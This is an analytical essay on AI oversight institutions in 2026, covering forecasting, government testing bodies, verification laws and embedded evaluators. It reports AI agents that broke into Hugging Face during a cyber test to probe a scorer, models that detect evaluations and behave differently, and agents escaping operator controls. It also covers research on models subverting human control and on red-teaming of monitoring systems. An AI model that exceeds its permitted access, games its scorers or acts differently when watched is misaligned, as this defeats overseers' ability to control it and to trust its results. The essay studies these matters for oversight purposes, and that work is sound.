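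Unlike the grain price, which was a fact about grain that day, a forecast median is a fact about forecasters until the question resolves. A question about next month's oil price resolves quickly, so the comparison with the market is fair there. A question about AGI may take decades to resolve, and one about extinction will never be checked. Forecasts on these questions get their standing from the platform's record on easier questions and from the scientific look of a decimal point. This puts the platform closer to the court psychiatrists, whose hospital training gave weight to reports that nobody tested.

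Panels also differ from markets in that an organizer chooses the members. The head of Sentinel values forecasts because they create common knowledge, a number that everyone knows everyone else has seen, but he warns that this makes them tempting as propaganda. An organizer can ask leading questions, recruit like-minded forecasters, and collect probabilities from people who lose nothing by being wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

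### Do forecasts change decisions?

The eighteenth-century governments that Foucault described came to accept the market as a test. In 2026, forecasters began to argue over whether anyone acts on forecasts, after *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and work. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold for about a year. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he could find no decision that had clearly improved as a result. He contrasted this with other causes, which had freed hens from cages or saved some 200,000 lives from malaria. He thought forecasting survived as a community pastime that feels productive because people enjoy being right when others are wrong.

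Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that its work had informed decisions on AI companies' capability thresholds and that it had advised senior American national security officials, but that he could not share the details. He gave a smaller example that he could discuss publicly. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected most existing AI benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, told the institute that this forecast had contributed to its decision to fund better ones. He compared forecasting to the work of think tanks and research organizations such as Epoch AI, whose influence is also diffuse. He added that policymakers cannot easily cite an ordinary forecasting platform in a government report because the experts they usually rely on do not take part, so the institute recruits those experts.

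He conceded that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI had disappointed him, and that he did not know whether forecasting research would have enough impact. But he argued that documenting who was wrong is useful in itself, because governments are about to make expensive decisions on the advice of people who disagree with one another.

His critics were not satisfied. The original author said that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. Another commenter called the field's claims of importance circular and noted that forecasting can influence a decision without improving it. Rosenberg agreed that the public evidence was thin and said that the institute mainly showed its case studies to its funders, who judged them.

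The critics have the stronger argument on the evidence that outsiders can see. Defenders of forecasting argue that claims should be scored publicly, yet they are asking for trust in results that only they and their funders have seen. The results may still be true, and giving governments confidential advice is normal. But Coefficient Giving's word is weak independent evidence, because it had helped pay for the study of reciprocal scoring under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy.

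Rosenberg's hope that scores will reveal whom to trust has also had a setback. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, people who expected transformative AI before 2030 did about as well in a survey on near-term AI progress as people who expected it later. The commenter, who ran the next year's survey, thought readers were making too much of two well-known forecasters' high rankings, given how few questions there were.

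Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials ignore forecasts partly because they learn nothing about how to prevent a disaster from hearing that it has a 20% chance. Officials need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a disaster with and without a given rule. Karger and colleagues use masks to explain how these forecasts can mislead. Governments tend to order masks when deaths are rising, so a forecaster may rightly expect more deaths in a world with a mask order, even if she is sure that masks save lives. In the same way, governments might pause AI development only after a serious accident, and forecasters would then associate pauses with danger. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by having forecasters assume that a policy began at once, with everything else unchanged. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated the effects of 13 Covid policies in this way, and their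 rankings converged. The researchers think the rankings hold up in hindsight, but no one could score them directly against outcomes, because the United States went through the pandemic under only one set of policies.

The head of Sentinel proposes tying funding to forecasts. A funder could promise $100 million for defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks and release it in stages as a trusted forecast of such an attack passes 5%, 50% and 75%. This would guarantee that the forecast mattered, but it would also give everyone who wanted the money, or wanted to withhold it, a reason to push the forecast up or down.

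Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform where people predict the results of social science studies, thinks most organizations interested in forecasts will do nothing substantial with them. She is preparing a randomized trial to test whether forecasts affect decisions.

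## Government testing: the UK AI Security Institute, joint exercises and the International AI Safety Report

A government that does not want to depend on forecasts, or on a lab's account of its own model, can hire people to test the models. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to do this in November 2023. Their staff have no model to sell and speak with the authority of the state, but so far they have tested the most advanced models only with the owners' consent.

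### What the UK institute can and cannot do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the UK institute to a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. The institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Both were technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

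*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the limits of the UK AI Security Institute's powers. Ministers created the institute without legislation. Labs give it access to their models voluntarily and can withdraw that access at any time. The institute cannot make a lab disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. If a lab refuses to let it test a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. When the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it found nothing alarming, had no time to test it, or never got access.

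The institute publishes reports on individual models and a wider *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI and calls the institute's accountability "adequate" but its power to correct or halt an AI system "failing". He notes that these are one author's judgments, though the second hardly depends on judgment, since the institute has no such power.

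In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to national security, leaving out bias and discrimination. The French ministerial circulars that Foucault read out in 1975 similarly changed the questions that court psychiatrists answered as official experts. An automated system that discriminates against job applicants does the same harm as before, but finding that harm is no longer the institute's job.

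Access can also depend on a foreign government. On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. According to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), testing resumed after work with the developers and the US government. Oppenheimer argued in 1953 that people who lose access to secret evidence soon give bad advice, however well informed they once were. The institute's experts ran the same risk through no fault of their own.

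Narayan told labs not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but announced no power to stop them. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

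On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. The warning was also an advertisement, as was OpenAI's later rating of Astra. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that governments wanted independent verification. Anthropic gave the institute early access. The institute had tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems.

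The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a set of separate challenges in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other kind is a simulated attack on a whole network, which requires a model to combine many skills in the right order. The institute built one called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to do so. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6,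 the next best model. It could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The institute noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had the same true success rate, near one half, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Completing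 Cooling Tower is better evidence, since no model had done so before.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access to them. It wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its simulations had no human defenders, lacked security software that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. But the institute also capped the computing budget for each attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap. A determined attacker with more money might get better results on the same network.

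People on both sides of the argument about Mythos could use this evidence. The institute used it to urge organizations to install security updates, control who can access their systems and keep proper logs. That advice is sound whether or not Mythos Preview can beat a good defence. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, emphasized that the institute had been unable to determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This is accurate, but a test without defenders gives no reason to think that defenders would have stopped the model. Epoch AI later gathered the public evidence because sceptics were still accusing Anthropic of exaggeration. The sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

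The institute had confirmed part of Anthropic's claim and stated the limits of its evidence. Anthropic had less reason than usual to mind a finding that the model was dangerous, because it had already said so. A better test of the institute's independence would be a case in which a lab called its model safe and the institute publicly disagreed.

### Who designs a joint test, and who runs it

The UK institute has the staff and money to run its own tests, but many governments do not, and since 2024 a network of national institutes has tested models jointly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through the published record of all three joint exercises to find out what each of the ten member institutes had done.

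| Exercise | Led the work | Ran models | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | The same three | None |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | The leaders and Australia | Annotated answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis of them |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) | The leaders, France, South Korea, Australia and the EU AI Office | Built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; translated and annotated in Kiswahili |

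Members discussed which categories of harm to test in the February 2025 exercise, but Singapore's institute ran the tests, putting over 6,000 translated prompts through two models on its own platform. An AI model scored the answers and human annotators checked the scores. Members including Japan, France, South Korea, Canada and Kenya annotated answers in their own languages. Singapore wrote the guide annotators used to judge the answers, and it led the analysis.

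Kenya's part grew in the July exercise, when it was one of only two institutes outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. These covered dangers that Kenyans face, but Singapore ran them on its own platform with its own scoring guides. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design, Kenya is the only one with no record of running a model.

Adan and colleagues describe this as a split between two kinds of authority. An evaluator has *design authority* if it decides what to test and how to score it. It has *infrastructure authority* if it controls the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs, so that nobody else can withdraw them at will. They also divide design authority into setting the rules and contributing content within others' rules. Kenya gained authority over content, so it could add a phishing task, but it relied on other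 people's instruments to judge whether a model had failed.

This division of labour matters for accuracy as well as fairness. In the July exercise, the AI systems that scored the answers disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya had no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot show that it caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice a bad score in Kiswahili had little power to change how answers were scored.

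They also applied the distinction to twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa. Only two gave African evaluators a high degree of independence: a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African collection of tweets for testing how well models recognise sentiment. In both, the African teams held design and infrastructure authority. Teams that designed their own tests but ran them on credits from companies such as OpenAI and Google were only partly independent. This result partly reflects how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. The South African project shows that infrastructure authority need not be expensive, since the team used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. But it did not need access to an unreleased frontier model, which no university can simply buy.

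A missing entry in the records means only that the published report did not mention a role, and the leaders may have described their own work more fully than others'. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model in any exercise. Either country may have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models and computing power. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build.

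Their distinction also fits the UK institute, though they have not yet applied it to evaluators in rich countries outside the joint exercises. The institute writes its own tests and pays for its own computers, but the labs control access to their closed models, so it needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos Preview. The labs' control mattered less in the first two joint exercises. The leaders tested models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so Singapore did not need a lab's permission.

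### How the International AI Safety Report states an agreement

Governments also produce joint statements about AI risk without testing anything. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, they agreed to support a report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report is meant to summarize the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, and it does not recommend policies.

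More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations gave advice, and reviewers from companies and civil society commented on drafts. The writers kept the final say over the content, so a government that nominates someone to Bengio's panel does not endorse every claim in the report by doing so. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. This commits governments more firmly to the result, but it also lets a delegation withhold agreement over a single sentence.

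The International AI Safety Report generally describes the range of opinion where experts disagree. On loss of control, the 2025 edition recorded that some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. This range is more informative than a forecasting panel's median, which hides such a split, but it does not show how many experts hold each view or which of them have the better arguments. It also depends on whom the organizers invited. Such a passage certifies that a serious disagreement exists, which is useful to a minister who has heard from lobbyists that no serious expert is worried, or that all of them are.

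The same people recur in these bodies. The UK institute supplies part of the secretariat that organizes work on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio is on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which he and his colleagues call an "agenda-focused complement" to the report. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Consensus, also helped lead the report's 2025 edition. Staff of the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the Consensus, and its organizers were encouraged by a high level of agreement on research priorities. Such agreement is worth having, but where the two documents agree, an official should not count them as independent sources. A lab can also more easily agree that a problem deserves research than that it should delay a model until somebody has solved the problem.

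### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under the Trump administration. It belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms.

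CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that it could test what a model was able to do as well as what it would do with safeguards in place. The labs had no legal duty to grant this access, which is deeper than most outsiders get. The agreements also supported testing in classified settings, whose results the public may never see. CAISI was also industry's main point of contact in the US government, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tested.

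By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its role was less certain. The Associated Press (AP) wrote on 8 November that staff had started reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The AP story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes a tiny division without a permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* dates the halt to August and reports that one director lost the job within days in April and that a successor resigned after a few months. Head Topics is a less reliable source and seems to retell the AP story.

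The centre still drafts guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it worked with two American security agencies on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. But it seems to have stopped publishing how particular models performed, which the public would need to know to compare its findings with the labs' system cards.

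### A check that depends on the people it checks

The case for state testers is that the labs do not write the tests. The UK institute chose the 32 steps of its simulated attack, ran rival companies' models through them, and published the result together with its limits. Anthropic could not have given the same assurance about its own model, however honest it was. A buyer or foreign government also has more reason to believe a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it comes from a body that competes with neither company.

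But a lab decides whether the test happens at all. An institute that publishes damaging findings may not get access to the next model, and its staff know this even if nobody mentions it. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that critics thought the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but sees its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. Nothing in the Mythos tests suggests that the institute softened its findings, but self-censorship would be hard to see from outside, and staff might censor themselves by not proposing certain tests.

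Governments put pressure on the testing bodies too. The British government cut bias from its institute's remit, and the American centre now answers informally to the White House, which also wants American companies to win the race for advanced AI. A state body can be independent of every lab and still be unable to publish what its own government dislikes. The threat to Oppenheimer also came from the state that employed him. On present evidence, the British institute is a real check on the labs' claims but not on their decisions, while the American centre has become hard to assess because it publishes so little.

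*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models or stop an unsafe one. Under the committee's plan, as summarized in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would give them technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules, with powers to demand independent verification, pause dangerous training and block a release. This division of labour is close to the one Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power.

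Labs may be franker with the institute if it stays separate from the regulator, because its testers cannot punish them. This advantage would weaken once the regulator began to act on the institute's findings, since labs would then have the same reason to be guarded with both. A legal right of access would still settle whether a lab may refuse a test, which is the institute's most obvious weakness, but it would not make the tests conclusive. Rost cites research in which models recognized with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and a model that behaves differently under test can mislead even an inspector with full legal powers.

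## Licensed verifiers and evaluators embedded in the labs

A legal right of access would settle who may enter a lab, but lawmakers also have to decide whose assessments of AI systems should count. During 2026 many of them took up proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a state licenses or designates to assess AI systems and that the developers do not control. The last item in Foucault's 1976 list of the elements of a regime of truth is the status of the people charged with saying what counts as true, which an IVO law sets by statute.

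### What each measure requires

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American laws and bills up to October 2026. The table lists the main ones alongside the White House accord and the European Union's AI Act.

| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves voluntary or open |
|---|---|---|
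| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Organizations that want to be IVOs need the state's designation by 2028 | Developers need not hire one |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Whether anyone commissions an audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | The state sets risk standards and may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot | Companies choose whether to submit a system |
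| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | No state body approves the auditors |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill of July 2026 | The largest developers would undergo assessment by a licensed IVO every six months | Nothing binds anyone unless Congress passes it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing enforceable | Companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
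| EU AI Act, Commission powers since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models must give information and access on request | Regular outside evaluation comes from a code that companies choose to sign |

California's SB 813 regulates the organizations that verify AI labs, but not the labs themselves. To be designated as a verifier, an organization must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Designation may become valuable if insurers or customers start asking for a designated verifier's opinion, but a lab with something to hide can decline to hire one.

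Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting those whose systems an IVO has verified obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, presumably to help their defence if someone sues. The French courts that Foucault described presumed a psychiatrist's report to be true because of who had signed it, and Connecticut gives a similar advantage to the signature of an approved verifier. The state at least sets the standards in advance, which the courts did not do for the psychiatrists.

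Illinois is the only state in the survey that already requires developers to accept outside audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law, under which the auditor checks compliance with a section that requires each developer to publish its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most such frameworks commit companies to little, and an audit can confirm that a company kept a weak commitment without making it any stronger. The developer also hires the auditor, who must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies.

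The FRONTIER AI Act would bind the largest developers and let the Commerce Department license the verifiers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) defended the bill by comparing it to aviation, where Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. Nolan (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But the bill relies on the federal testing centre to develop evaluation standards, and that centre now answers informally to the White House and has stopped publishing its research.

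On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI and reports that the accord has no legal force. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company reads the result.

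The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access to the source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may open an evaluation only to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale. For regular testing it depends on a code of practice whose signatories agree to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators".

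All of these measures need a definition of the danger verifiers should look for, and companies are trying to supply it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill, which Anthropic put to Congress in October, that would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Neither the draft nor OpenAI's thresholds cover discrimination in hiring. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to examine systems where people use them, including in offices and public services, and to limit each finding to the version and use they tested. Some of the researchers come from organizations that evaluate AI in everyday use, so a broader remit would bring them work, but the gap they describe is real.

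### Six days at OpenAI

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn when no law gives them access. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that later led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cyber test. On 26 August OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their findings the same day. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and METR reported that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board.

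OpenAI had the model, the infrastructure and the logs. It gave two METR researchers and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt two days in its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock and colleagues add that the three could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

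To read 70,000 items in six eight-hour days, three people would each have to read about eight a minute. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and admitted in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that researchers lack good methods for overseeing many AI agents working together.

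The reports published that day rest on different records. OpenAI could trace events through its own systems, whereas the outsiders could vouch only for what the agents' records showed, often as summarized by other AI agents. METR judged that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Bad summaries are especially likely to distort a judgment about motive, because it depends on a careful reading of the agents' reasoning.

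METR and Redwood wrote up their own findings, and their frankness about the weaknesses suggests that OpenAI did not soften the text. But OpenAI decided who got access, for how long and to which records. The shared release date also suggests that the organizations coordinated publication.

People disagree more about the value of the investigation than about the attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later counted the investigation among its "years of work with third party evaluators". Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, called it "not exactly a complete study", and Greenblatt's remarks are closer to that view. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state still has to prove this, but a team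 that OpenAI had invited to study one incident could hardly have found a pattern across 80.

### The promises of September

Charnock and colleagues call it "embedded assessment" when independent evaluators, typically working in a developer's own offices, get access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

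On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access the same day. Within a month the two companies were negotiating over what the evaluators could publish.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who knew of the talks. They said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it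 had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve full reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

The fear about secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who learns how a lab trains its best model knows something worth billions of dollars to its rivals. But another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a lab most wants to protect is often the information needed to judge risk.

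On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

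Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more doubtful. On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic's rule about approving new evaluators' reports would presumably apply. Kalkar and colleagues cite the partnership as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for.

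The same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It called for evaluators that labs neither own nor govern, that accept no payment that depends on their findings, and that have no other significant business with the labs. Accenture fits the last condition badly. In December 2025, it and Anthropic had announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, which included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Unlike a small non-profit, Accenture has expertise in auditing large organizations, but it would lose business if its relationship with Anthropic soured.

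### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fullest arrangement, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

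The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its case. Apollo may publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

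This last rule is a small example of what Foucault meant by the means of separating true statements from false ones. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week in August, the statement counts as evidence inside the building but has no standing outside it until OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds a record. The rule protects readers from gossip and OpenAI from a mistaken or resentful employee. It also gives OpenAI, the company under assessment, a say over whose testimony counts. Apollo's right to report a refusal limits that power but doesn't remove it.

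Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company if anyone else approaches it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

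The other three assessors have narrower tasks:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the access that the two have agreed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed.
- Transluce, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
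- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. He welcomes the programme, because OpenAI was not forced to start it, but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. It linked the programme to the White House accord, which is easier to satisfy because it leaves the terms to the company.

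### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Investors relied on ratings that understated the risk. Kalkar and colleagues see the same flaw in AI evaluation when a lab chooses and pays its own evaluator.

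They propose that companies keep paying for evaluations but no longer choose their evaluators. A law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would assign a qualified IVO to each job and pay it for completing set stages of the work, regardless of its conclusions. American drug companies already pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and publicly traded companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta uses an irrevocable trust to finance the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

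The proposal also covers disputes over access. An evaluator would write down in advance what it wanted to test and which records it needed. If the company objected, a neutral arbitrator would decide. The evaluator could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding records. At OpenAI in August, three investigators who lacked infrastructure data had no arbitrator to turn to.

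AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Under the standard, people should take no part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it. Anthropic's published criteria also rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling the company advice on how to fix the problems they find, as American law restricts what financial auditors may sell to the firms they audit.

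An independent audit may still find little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which the researchers consider the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the next level, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company's practices as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. A minister or an insurer could use a published level to judge how much weight to give an evaluator's name on a system card. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. Many of them work for organizations that would perform the audits,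 including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they are proposing oversight of their own employers.

### Knowledge or dependence

Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks are visible only from inside the company. A tester who sends questions to a finished model cannot learn whether the company's monitors miss misbehaviour by its internal agents, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a right for evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board.

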